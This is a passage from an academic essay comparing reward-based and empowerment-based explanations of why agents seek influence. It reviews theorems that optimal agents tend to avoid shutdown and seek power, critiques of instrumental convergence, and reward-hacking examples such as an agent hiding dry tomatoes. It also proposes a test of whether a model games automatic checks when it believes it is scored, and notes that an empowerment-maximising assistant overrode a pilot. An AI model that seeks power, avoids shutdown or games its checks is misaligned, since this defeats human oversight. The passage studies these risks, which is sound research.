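Both sides can cite these results. The agents follow a reward signal throughout their lives, and play and curiosity are two of the things it rewards, as in the middle form of the reward-first account. But rewarding only fitness worked badly, and in one case disastrously, as Klyubin and colleagues would have expected.

The reward-first claim is weaker than it looks, because the search considered only reward functions and so could not have found anything else. But the winning rewards were not empowerment either. In the worm experiment, an agent that maximised one-step empowerment would starve. It would stay in the middle of the column that joins the corridors, where it has four possible outcomes, or 2 bits, compared with 1 bit at the end of an empty corridor.

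The box experiment hardly fits empowerment any better. An agent beside a closed box can open it or leave it shut, but it can do nothing with an open one. A drive for potential empowerment would therefore favour closed boxes. The best reward functions instead rewarded opening them. This is closer to White's effectance, the pleasure of having an effect, except that this reward never wears off.

Selection seems to have produced rewards suited to one kind of world. The extra reward for eating when both boxes were open helped agents only because of how fast the boxes closed, and the researchers had chosen that speed so that running between the boxes would be worthwhile. If the boxes had closed almost at once, an agent would have done better to stay beside one, and the same reward would have been a handicap.

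However, the search could not have found a drive for empowerment, because none of the candidate rewards included one. The worlds also differed only in where the food was, and specific rewards should do best when worlds are that similar. A general drive should be most useful when a species' food, body or surroundings change and a liking for boxes no longer helps.

A fairer test would add an empowerment term to the candidate reward functions and use more varied worlds, with food in boxes in some and behind doors or under movable stones in others. If the best reward function gave that term a large weight alongside eating and novelty, that would support the middle view. Testing whether specific drives grow out of a general one would require another experiment, in which some populations started with only a drive for empowerment and others with no drives, to see whether the first group evolved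 useful specific drives sooner.

### Empowerment with a goal attached

Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, has since helped to develop a version that includes other goals. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, accept that survival forces organisms to do things that empowerment cannot express. They therefore count only the influence an agent can have while still doing well enough at its task:

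𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s), provided that the average of Q(s, a) is at least q

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it begins with the action sequence a, and q is the least it will accept. If q is very low, the result is ordinary empowerment. As q rises, the agent must use sequences that lead away from the goal less often, and its empowerment falls.

One test of this used a nine-by-nine grid where the agent lost a point for every step until it reached its goal. Looking two steps ahead, an agent that ignored the goal had 1.93 bits of empowerment on average. Using that full range of options would have lost it 1.78 points, the equivalent of nearly two extra steps. When the agent accepted only the best routes, its empowerment was close to 0 in almost every square, because there was usually only one good way to go.

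An agent that optimises both empowerment and progress towards a goal needs a weight, μ, for how much the goal matters. In one simulated world, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel, where the agent would have few options. With μ at 0.03, the agent stopped at the entrance. At 0.04 it stopped one square inside, and at 0.17 it went through and reached the goal. If the goal had been food, the agents with the two lower weights would have starved. The researchers supply the goal as a separate reward and choose its weight. In an animal built this way, natural selection would have to do both, as the middle view supposes.

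Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that keeping options open is worth some loss of reward because goals can change without warning. In another grid, an agent with a low μ took a longer route around a tunnel, while a second agent took the shortest route through it. After five to eight steps, the researchers moved the goal to a random square. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent that avoided the tunnel did about as well as the other after the move, or slightly better. This is weak evidence, because the scores left out any reward the agent had already lost by taking the detour.

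The agent in the tunnel also planned as if its goal would never change. If it had known that the goal might move, it could have taken the open route for reward alone, whenever the expected reward justified the detour. But it would have needed some idea of which goals were likely and how often they changed. An agent with a drive for empowerment keeps its options open without knowing either, which would be useful to a young animal that does not yet know what it will need.

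## Planners that seek power whatever their goal

An agent that can plan ahead may seek influence without any drive for it. A person who wants almost anything can work out that money would help them get it. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to advanced AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, are useful for so many ends that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. This is the strongest way to derive the pursuit of influence from the pursuit of reward, and Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

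### A fork with four endings

Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to a single final state, where the agent will stay forever. The right path leads to a junction from which it can reach any of three other final states. The rewards of the four final states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent knows the rewards and cares only about its long-run average reward, so it should head for the best final state, which is on the right with probability 3/4.

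Counting gives the same answer. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the final states, 18 put the 4 on the right. Turner and colleagues count rearrangements like these to compare the two paths without assuming how likely any particular reward function is.

They define an agent's power as how well it could do, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

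V*(s) is the total discounted reward an agent can get from state s onwards if it acts perfectly. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent cannot change where it already is. E averages over the possible reward functions, and the fraction converts the total into an amount per step. If each reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the final state on the left has a POWER of 0.5, the average of one draw, and the junction has 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

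Empowerment ranks the two places in the same order, but it grows differently as the number of final states increases:

| Final states to choose from | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 3.17 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 6.63 |

Going from 9 options to 99 more than doubles empowerment but adds only 0.09 to POWER. An agent that wants options only for the reward they bring should therefore give up little to get more once it has plenty. Extra options would remain valuable at higher numbers if a few states held enormous rewards.

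### What the theorem requires

The theorem applies to worlds with a finite number of states and actions, in which the agent can always observe its current state and follows an optimal policy. The path with more options must include a copy of the other path's options, though the copy may consist of different states. If the agent discounts the future, the copy has to match step by step, and few environments are that regular. If the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, only the places where it could end up have to match. For any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states then favour the larger set of those places as favour the smaller.

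Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which they treat as a final state from which an agent can reach nothing else. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost gets one ending, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's actual score. The result concerns only where agents end up. A robot may well pause in the middle of a room, but for most goals it will not stay there, whereas a program that maximises empowerment gains nothing by leaving.

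An optimal agent sometimes passes up power. Suppose an agent can enter room A through one door or room B through another, and one-way passages run from A to B and from B to a third room, C. It can settle in any of the rooms. The agent can reach all three rooms from A but only two from B, so A has a POWER of 0.75 and B has 0.67. Yet an agent that discounts the future very slightly should choose A's door only when A is the best room, which happens a third of the time. When B or C is best, going through A only delays the agent. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same figures to show that the theorem is not true by definition.

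They also conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but note that they have not proved this about any real AI system. Trained systems are rarely optimal and seldom see the whole state of the world.

### Seeking power without wanting it

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It requires only that the agent's way of deciding is "retargetable", meaning that whenever some setting leads the agent to the smaller set of outcomes, a rearranged setting would lead it to the larger one. At the fork, each assignment of rewards that sends the agent left has three rearrangements that send it right, because the highest reward can swap places with any of the three on the right. A program that goes left whatever its settings is not retargetable.

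The newer theorem covers more agents, but we can infer less from it about what they want. Turner and Tadepalli count random choice as retargetable, and an agent that picked one of the four final states at random would also go right three times out of four. So agents usually taking the path with more options does not show that they choose it for the options.

The planner at the fork knows the rewards and goes right only if the best final state is there. The other two final states on the right don't affect its choice. If the best state is on the left, the planner loses nothing by giving up the options on the right. An observer who doesn't know the planners' goals can predict that most will go right, but no individual planner needs to want influence. An agent that valued influence for itself would sometimes go right even when the highest reward was on the left.

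A planner that has to choose before it learns the rewards should seek influence, but only because having more options raises the reward it can expect. If rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, the right path is worth 0.75 per step on average and the left 0.5, so the planner should give up as much as 0.25 per step to go right.

### Learners without foresight

An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to prefer the path with more options. A learner that cares about later rewards but cannot plan can value that path only after taking it and finding something good. The theorem therefore does not imply that a newborn would seek influence it has never used.

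After such a learner has met many forks with different rewards, junctions with more exits might become a secondary reward for it. But it would first have to recognise that the junctions were alike, which young babies would probably find hard.

Turner and colleagues also define power relative to what an agent knows how to do. Their example has five final states. Three are easy to reach, but each of the other two requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are again between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 0.5. Once it has learned to reach the three easy states, it has 0.75, and it would have 0.83 if it learned to reach all five. The world does not change, so this measure, unlike the original empowerment formula, can rise through learning alone.

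### How strong the incentive is

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that counting reward functions can predict what real agents will do. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Splitting the single state on the left of the fork into nine that differ only in the number of sheep would make the left path best with probability 9/12, or 3/4.

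Thorstad accepts that a sensible agent would value all the versions about equally, but then we can no longer use the number of states to judge how likely an agent is to prefer them. The 3/4 figure rests on the assumption that each final state has an independent reward, and whether that is reasonable depends on how someone has divided the world into states.

He also objects to assuming that an agent could easily have had the rearranged goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but his upbringing and capacity to learn made that unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't make it more likely. Training can similarly favour some goals over others. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful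 power seeking.

Even an agent that finds power useful may not seek much of it. Thorstad gives the example that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity could reduce an agent's options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with.

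*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more limited version of the idea. It considers agents with randomly generated goals that choose between gambles. If one path offers every gamble available on the other and at least one more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If one path lets the agent improve on the other path's gambles in every direction, the agent will almost certainly take it, and will accept some risk to do so.

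Tarsney also shows that an extra option may make no difference to which path random agents choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and C always has a 1/6 chance. The first path gives a 1/2 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B. The second path lets the agent choose between two options. One gives a 1/3 chance of A and a 1/2 chance of B, and the other gives a 1/6 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B. Agents that prefer A to B take the first path and agents that prefer B to A take the second, so random agents split evenly although the second path has more options. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney concludes that we often can't rank the alternatives by power without information about the agent's goals. He expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

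*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid assumptions about how goals are distributed. It argues that a human's ability to override an agent disadvantages the agent whatever its goal, but concedes that a prediction requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

### An ideal learner with an empowerment term

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power seeking can also be intrinsic. They start from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward seeker. AIXI considers every computable world, gives more weight to those that fit its experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A variant called Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Hayashi and Takahashi give it this rule:

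choose the action a with the highest Q(a) − λ log[ π*(a) / ζ(a) ]

Q(a) is the total reward the agent expects after action a, π*(a) is the probability that an optimal agent would take it, and ζ(a) is the probability Self-AIXI assigns to taking it itself. The weight λ sets how much the second term matters, and with λ = 0 the agent is the original Self-AIXI.

The logarithm, averaged over an optimal agent's actions, measures how far Self-AIXI's expected behaviour is from optimal behaviour. Hayashi and Takahashi show that a quantity they call variational empowerment equals the information passing from actions to the future, minus this gap. As Self-AIXI learns, the gap shrinks to zero. They conclude that universal AI maximises variational empowerment, and that it may seek power for its own sake as well as for reward.

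Calling this term an empowerment bonus looks mostly like a relabelling. Suppose an agent's best action is to walk through a one-way door into a cell that contains a large reward. An optimal agent will go in. If Self-AIXI assigns a 50% probability to going in, the gap between its prediction and the optimal policy is 1 bit. At 90% the gap is 0.15 bits, and at 100% it is 0. The supposed empowerment bonus has improved by a full bit, although the agent is about to give up nearly all its options.

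The reason is that ζ predicts an action from what happened before it, so Self-AIXI can predict its own actions perfectly even if they change nothing. In Belikov's recipe, the guessing model is also given what happened afterwards, so the model's success depends on whether different actions have different effects.

Hayashi and Takahashi also say that the added term leaves Self-AIXI's eventual performance as good as AIXI's. If so, we could not tell from how much reward the finished agent gets whether it had an empowerment bonus. Their result would be a discovery only if it showed that an ideal reward learner prefers more options even when they cannot bring more reward. In their illustration, an agent chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which offers more control and a better chance of finding valuable strategies. A far-sighted reward seeker would choose that region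 too.

Conversely, a drive to explore can be written as a reward. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) discusses the "maximum occupancy" principle, on which an agent tries to take as many different paths through the world as it can. Such an agent values food because starving would end its exploration. The formula for this principle is a reward function that rewards the agent for improbable actions and states.

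### Whether the pursuit of power would stop

A planner that seeks influence only as a means should stop seeking it once more influence would no longer help. At the fork, it goes to the best final state and stays there, where its empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that maximised only empowerment would stay at the fork if it could and never enter a final state.

For AI systems, much therefore depends on whether the goal can be completed, like making one cup of coffee, or is open-ended, like earning as much as possible. Even after completing a limited task, a planner might seek influence to check or protect the result. The agents in Turner and colleagues' shutdown argument never finish, because they keep collecting reward at every step.

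A designer could reduce instrumental power seeking by giving a system limited goals and little to gain from extra resources, but an intrinsic drive for influence would remain after the task was done. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that even an AI scientist that pursued truth purely out of curiosity could seek power in ways that conflict with human interests.

### Helping people by giving them options

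Cannell, who traces most human drives to empowerment, sees instrumental convergence as an opportunity. He argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that if nearly all long-term goals require similar means, an AI system could help people just by maximising their empowerment instead of its own, without a detailed model of what they value.

He cites an early test by Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques, in which one program assisted another, the "leader", without being told the leader's goal. The assistant tried to increase the number of states the leader could reach. It opened a door for the leader and, if it planned far enough ahead, moved aside so that the leader could collect a large reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel to keep the leader out of a place with few options. In a game of tag, assistants trained to protect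 the leader's choices did better than those trained with direct supervision.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, connected this kind of help to human reward mathematically. Their assistant maximises a person's effective empowerment, the influence she actually exercises. They prove that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√𝔈 ≤ (β/e) × J

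Here 𝔈 is the person's effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward across possible goals, e is about 2.72, and β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones. Quadrupling effective empowerment therefore doubles the minimum average reward the theorem guarantees.

The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and that every state is reachable. The guarantee applies to the average over these goals, so it offers little assurance to a person with one unusual goal. Doubling β, which measures how decisive people are, also halves the guaranteed minimum. Someone who always makes the same choice has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, even if it is the choice she wants to make.

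People also want to do things that reduce their options. Charlie Steiner, a reader of Cannell's essay, objected that an AI seeking to empower him would want him to accumulate resources and never use them. Another reader gave the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. The same reader described an experiment in which a program helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave the pilot's empowerment too much weight, the program overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, because landing would have reduced the pilot's options.

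Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that for an agent with limited fuel and years of life ahead, landing safely would be the empowering choice. He also argued that some apparent spending is an exchange, since a submarine trip costs money but gives a person knowledge and a story to tell. He accepted that an expensive meal eaten alone does reduce future options, and proposed that an AI should learn people's short-term wishes directly and use empowerment for the long term.

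This is a large concession, because the AI would then need a model of human values after all, and would have to decide when the long term begins. If it looks only a few seconds ahead, it hovers, and if it looks ahead forever, it always prefers saving to spending. Instrumental convergence supports bringing a person to the junction when nobody knows which final state she prefers. Once she has decided, a helpful assistant should let her go on to the state she chose, but one that cares only about her empowerment would try to keep her at the junction.

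Such an assistant might also try to change what she wants. One reader asked how the formula would rule out an AI that spends Monday making someone more power-hungry so that she accumulates more from Tuesday onwards. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than humans could produce the wealth itself. That makes the manipulation less useful, but the formula still doesn't count it as a harm.

### The training signal and the trained agent's goal

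The original theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal, and Turner later rejected this as a description of trained AI systems. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the theorem, calling the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct, but he objected that it misrepresented what reward does in training. He referred readers to his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which includes the example of the agent that learns to want pizza.

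The paper with Tadepalli partly avoids this problem by treating the reward function as a setting of the training process. If changing that setting reliably changes which outcomes the trained system produces, the counting argument can apply even when reward is not the system's goal.

Thorstad describes two simple programs that show how hard it is to infer a goal from training. One received reward for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. It may have wanted the reward, or training may just have strengthened the habit. The other learned to open chests with keys. When there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests, so its goal differed from the one its designers trained it to pursue. Keys are a means of opening chests, so this is a small example of how training on a reward can produce an agent that pursues influence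 past the point where it is useful.

Language models' goals are harder to identify. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests. It rejected both, the second because the game gave points only for opening chests. He takes these answers as evidence that such models understand people's intentions too well to make the simple programs' mistakes. But the answers are weak evidence about a model's goals, because a model that pursued its training reward would also have good reason to give answers that people approve of.

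A better test would give a model programming tasks in which a shortcut passes the automatic checks without solving the user's problem. In some runs the model would have good evidence that a program was scoring its work, and in others that nothing was. A model that optimises for a high score should use the shortcut when it has evidence of scoring and would have no reason to use it otherwise. A model that learned the shortcut as a habit should use it in both cases, and one that aims to solve the user's problem should do so properly in both. The model that optimises for a high score would have the most direct reason of the three to seek control over the program that computes it.

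## Whether every behaviour can be explained as reward seeking

A trained program's goal is hard to infer from its behaviour, even when its designers know which reward they used. With animals and people, nobody knows the reward in advance, and a theorist can always propose another. A theorist could say that rats press a bar for light because they like light, that toddlers wander around an empty room because they like walking, and that players choose versatile objects because they like making discoveries. Each suggestion is plausible, but if a theorist could find a reward for anything an agent might do, we would learn nothing about the agent from finding one.

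### A reward function for any behaviour

There is a simple recipe for such a reward function. Watch what the agent does in each situation, then define

r(s, a) = 1 if a is the action the agent takes in situation s, and 0 otherwise

If a theorist assigns the maximum reward, 1 per step, to whatever the agent does in each situation, the agent's behaviour is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total reward is 10, the maximum possible. Even behaviour that repeatedly injures the agent counts as optimal by this measure. If the agent's behaviour depends on what happened earlier, the theorist can include that history in the situation.

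Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out an even easier recipe in a 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. If the reward is the same whatever the agent does, every behaviour earns the same total and is therefore optimal, even tossing a coin at every fork. The first recipe cannot make coin tossing better than always going left, but a constant reward makes the two equally good.

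More sensible reward functions are also hard to tell apart. Barto and colleagues note that adding a constant to a reward function leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. In their world of boxes, an agent that gets 1 point for eating and 0 otherwise should act like one that gets 0 for eating and loses a point at every other step, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent enjoys food or dislikes being without it.

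Any behaviour can be explained as reward seeking if the theorist can choose the reward after seeing the behaviour. Suppose a rat always turns left in a maze and finds water there. One theorist proposes that water is the reward, and another proposes a reward of 1 point for each left turn. Both proposals fit what the rat has done. If the experimenter moves the water to the right, the first theorist predicts that the rat will learn to turn right. The second either predicts that the rat will keep turning left or waits to see what it does and rewrites the reward function. A reward explanation is informative when the theorist fixes the reward and then tests it under changed conditions.

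### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton further proposed, in the paper *Reward is enough*, that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. In one of their examples, a squirrel that needs to keep itself fed has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels, so a simple reward in a complicated world could produce many abilities.

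The first claim is about what goals are, and the second is about where abilities come from. If the second claim is right, an agent would learn to gain influence because influence brings reward, as the instrumental version of the reward-first account says. But the second claim could be wrong even if the first is right, since a goal may be easy to write as a reward and still be almost impossible to learn to achieve from that reward.

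It may seem that the recipe for any behaviour has already proved the reward hypothesis. It hasn't, because a goal is more than one course of behaviour. A goal also ranks the outcomes an agent never reaches. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which rankings a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that it fits a reward if and only if it meets five conditions:

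- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two prospects, even if it is indifferent between them. Someone who can't rank justice against mercy at all fails this.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
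- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes goals that put safety above any amount of money.
- **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same first step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them by some factor, but it can't reverse the agent's preference.

The first four conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice, and they are enough to give every history a score. Bowling and colleagues could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the score, but that amount might depend on everything that had ever happened to the agent. The fifth condition makes a simpler reward possible. It lets them write the score as

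u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is a reward that depends only on that step, and γ(t) is a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

Some ordinary goals fail these conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while being late no more than 10% of the time. Route A earns £10 and is never late, and route B earns £30 but is late 20% of the time, so the company must prefer A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the driver takes the chosen route or waits at the rank, which earns nothing and makes nobody late. Choosing A now earns £5 on average with no lateness, while choosing B earns £15 with 10% lateness, which is just acceptable, so the company prefers B. This reversal violates independence, so no reward of the ordinary kind can express the company's goal.

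Psychologists have shown many times that people break these conditions too. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person's goals are distinct from her behaviour in pursuing them, so she may have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. This is a fair answer, but it means inconsistent choices can't refute the hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis less useful as a theory of what people do.

### Tasks that no standard reward can express

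Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that can't be expressed by a standard reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They imagine a designer, Alice, who must get a learner, Bob, to do a task using only rewards. She can't do this for the task "always move the same direction" on a grid where the state is just Bob's position. Bob may go north, south, east or west, as long as he always goes the same way.

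A smaller example shows why rewards can't capture tasks like this. A robot moves back and forth between two rooms, and in each room it presses a red or a blue button. Alice wants it to use different colours in the two rooms and doesn't mind which goes where. Both acceptable patterns, red-blue and blue-red, must therefore earn the maximum, M, per round trip. Between them, these patterns use all four combinations of room and colour, so the rewards for these combinations add up to 2M. The unacceptable patterns, red-red and blue-blue, use the same four combinations, so together they also earn 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M, and the robot has no reason to avoid them.

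Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small worlds, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward, so the problem also arises outside specially chosen puzzles. Sets whose members differed more were harder to express as a reward.

The robot's problem goes away if its state includes the last button it pressed, because Alice can then reward it for switching to a button of a different colour. Bowling and colleagues trace examples of this type to their fifth condition, and Abel's group later removed the difficulty by adding to the state. Animals remember what they have just done, so these results are only weak evidence against the reward-first account of animals.

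Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several worlds even though no single reward works in all of them. A theorist who chooses a new reward for each experiment will therefore succeed more often than one who must use the same reward throughout. But the second theorist's explanation is less circular, because an experiment could show it to be wrong.

### Being described by a reward and being driven by one

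These proofs are about whether a suitable reward function exists. They don't show that any part of the agent computes it, or that the agent learned from it. *Reward is enough* makes a claim about what produces abilities, which can't be established by proving that behaviour can be described as reward seeking. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) questions whether maximising reward is a sufficient theory of what an agent should do, and proposes a way for agents to make value judgements without reward.

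We also can't use the reward hypothesis to choose between reward and empowerment. If an agent wants only to be in places where it has many options, we can give each place a reward equal to its empowerment in bits, and the agent's goal then fits the hypothesis perfectly. Defenders of the empowerment-first account could therefore accept everything Bowling and colleagues prove. They disagree with the reward-first side about which reward agents seek and whether other rewards come from it.

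A reward function that describes an agent's behaviour may not have caused it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes Eko, an artificial agent that researchers left on an island with no assigned task. Eko built things and made up games. It also learned, by writing its discoveries into text files and later reusing them on tasks it hadn't been preparing for, while the weights of the underlying model stayed the same. A theorist could write a reward function that fits everything Eko did on the island, but no reward was adjusting the model while it played. If reward explains the behaviour, it must therefore do so through the model's earlier training.

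### Butler on pleasure and Meehl on reinforcement

The worry is much older than reinforcement learning. In 1726 the English clergyman Joseph Butler replied in print to people who held that everyone acts only for their own pleasure. He agreed that people enjoy getting what they want, but argued that this enjoyment depends on their already wanting it. A football supporter is delighted when her team wins because she wanted it to win, while a neighbour who doesn't care about football gets no pleasure from the same result. So the supporter's pleasure can't explain why she wanted the team to win.

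The same argument applies to influence. A person may enjoy being in charge only because she wanted power, so her enjoyment doesn't show that she sought power in order to enjoy it.

However, Butler's argument works better for achievements than for sensations. A newborn likes sugar the first time she tastes it, before she could have wanted it. In a reinforcement learner, too, the reward signal usually comes before the wanting. Control over a mobile could be similar. A baby can't want to control a particular mobile before she has any idea that she can, so if her first success pleases her, the pleasure may create the wish to control it.

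Psychologists met a similar problem in the law of effect, which holds that animals repeat actions that lead to reinforcement. Critics objected that the law was circular, because psychologists defined a reinforcer as anything that makes an animal repeat an action.

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, answered the charge of circularity in 1950 by proposing that we identify a reinforcer in one situation and then use it to predict what will happen in others. If a rat learns to press a lever when pressing brings sugar, we can classify sugar as a reinforcer for that rat. We can then predict that the rat will also learn to run a maze or pull a chain for sugar, and this prediction could be false. The argument isn't circular because the behaviour used to classify sugar as a reinforcer is different from the behaviour being predicted.

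Harlow's manipulation drive could pass or fail this test. If undoing a hasp is a reinforcer, monkeys should learn something unrelated, such as choosing a green card over a red one, when the only reward is a hasp to undo. Robert Butler's monkeys did something similar when they learned to tell objects apart for a look out of the window. White's objection to naming a new drive for each activity is much weaker if the named drive leads to predictions of this kind.

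The test also suits infants. Researchers could show a baby two shapes, where looking at one gives the baby half a minute of control over a mobile and looking at the other starts a replay of the same movements. If babies learned to look at the first shape, control would be reinforcing a different action from the one they use to move the mobile. The evidence would be even stronger if the same babies also worked for control over sounds.

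Meehl's answer has limits, because what counts as a reinforcer can depend on circumstances. In 1962 David Premack reported that thirsty rats would run to drink, but that rats with plenty of water and no recent access to a running wheel would drink to run. So a theorist has to state when each reinforcer works, as Hull did for food, and as a theory of control would have to do for novelty, tiredness and hunger. Byrnes's kinds of evidence for innate drives, such as behaviour that appears before an animal could have learned it, help with this because they don't depend on the behaviour the theorist wants to explain.

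### The same objection to empowerment

A theorist who explains behaviour by empowerment must also decide what the agent can sense, how far ahead it looks and which differences between outcomes count. If she makes these choices after seeing what the agent does, she can fit empowerment to almost any behaviour.

A theorist can explain why an agent goes to the corner of a room and stays there as empowerment seeking by choosing a suitable sensor. By the usual calculation, the agent has 1.58 bits of one-step empowerment in the corner and 2.32 in the middle, so it should prefer the middle. If its sensor instead reports which of its five actions it has just taken, but only when it took the action in the corner, and otherwise stays blank, the agent has 2.32 bits in the corner and 0 everywhere else. Staying in the corner then maximises its empowerment. A sensor that worked in different places at different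 times would explain pacing up and down in the same way.

How researchers define empowerment in real studies matters a great deal. They have measured it over an inventory, the recipes in a game and the outcomes in a player's own record. Kiefer reports that varying the length of the action and observation sequences, and the gap between them, turns empowerment into several other known descriptions of control. One version, in which the agent acts only at the first step, matches a form of "causal entropic forcing", a theory that explains intelligent behaviour as a push towards more varied futures. This generality appeals to mathematicians, but a critic can say that a formula with so many versions is as hard to refute as an unspecified reward.

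Reward seeking is a more flexible theory than empowerment, though. Once a theorist has fixed the sensors, the horizon and the list of outcomes, empowerment gives one number for each place, whereas she can choose the reward for every situation separately. She can also check an animal's senses by examining its eyes and ears. When researchers fix these details in advance, empowerment makes predictions that can fail. It predicted that toddlers would stay in the middle of the room, for example, and they did not. A defender could reply that the toddlers were practising for the distant future, but that would change the horizon after seeing the result.

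Meehl's remedy works here too. A researcher could choose the horizon and sensors that best predict where a toddler goes in one room, then keep them fixed while predicting where the toddler goes in another room with different furniture. The researcher could do the same with a reward for reaching toys and compare the two sets of predictions.

### Which goal explains a goal

Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, make two objections to theories based on external reward. First, these theories don't specify the reward function, so researchers must discover it, which is generally intractable. Second, they can lead to an endless regress. Suppose a woman goes to the well because she wants water. If she has several wants, something must decide which is active now. If that something is a further goal, it needs explaining too,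 and so on. The paper calls this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, the little man inside the head who would need a smaller man inside his own.

One proposal is that temporary goals, such as quenching thirst, serve a single permanent objective. Its proponents favour the maximum occupancy principle, under which agents seek varied paths through the world, and they regard empowerment as closely related.

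A single objective stops the regress, but so would anything else we declare to be at the top. We can ask why an animal wants to occupy many paths just as we can ask why it wants water. If the answer is that natural selection built it that way, the same answer applies to thirst. The mechanism that switches an animal between wants doesn't have to be a goal either. Low water in the blood triggers thirst through hormones and nerve cells, much as a thermostat turns on the heating, and neither process needs a goal of its own. So Byrnes's many drives can compete without a master drive above them.

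Moreno-Bote and colleagues also argue that reward seekers settle into a few repeated patterns, while real animals don't. They compared two versions of a simulated four-legged "ant". One maximised the variety of its paths, and it walked, jumped and turned. The other was rewarded for moving right and ended up only running to the right, as we would expect from such a narrow reward. Singh and colleagues' foragers also learned from a fixed reward function, but it rewarded them for doing things they hadn't done recently, so they kept moving from place to place.

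The one real difference between the theories is whether an agent that knows its world must still act at random. An agent that maximises a fixed reward depending only on the state and the action never needs to, because some predictable behaviour does at least as well, whereas an agent that maximises variety in its own actions must keep some randomness even when it has nothing left to learn. To test this, researchers would need animals that knew a situation thoroughly and had two equally good options. Lasting randomness would favour the variety principle, though imperfect memory or noise in the nervous system could also cause it.

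### Looking for the reward in the brain

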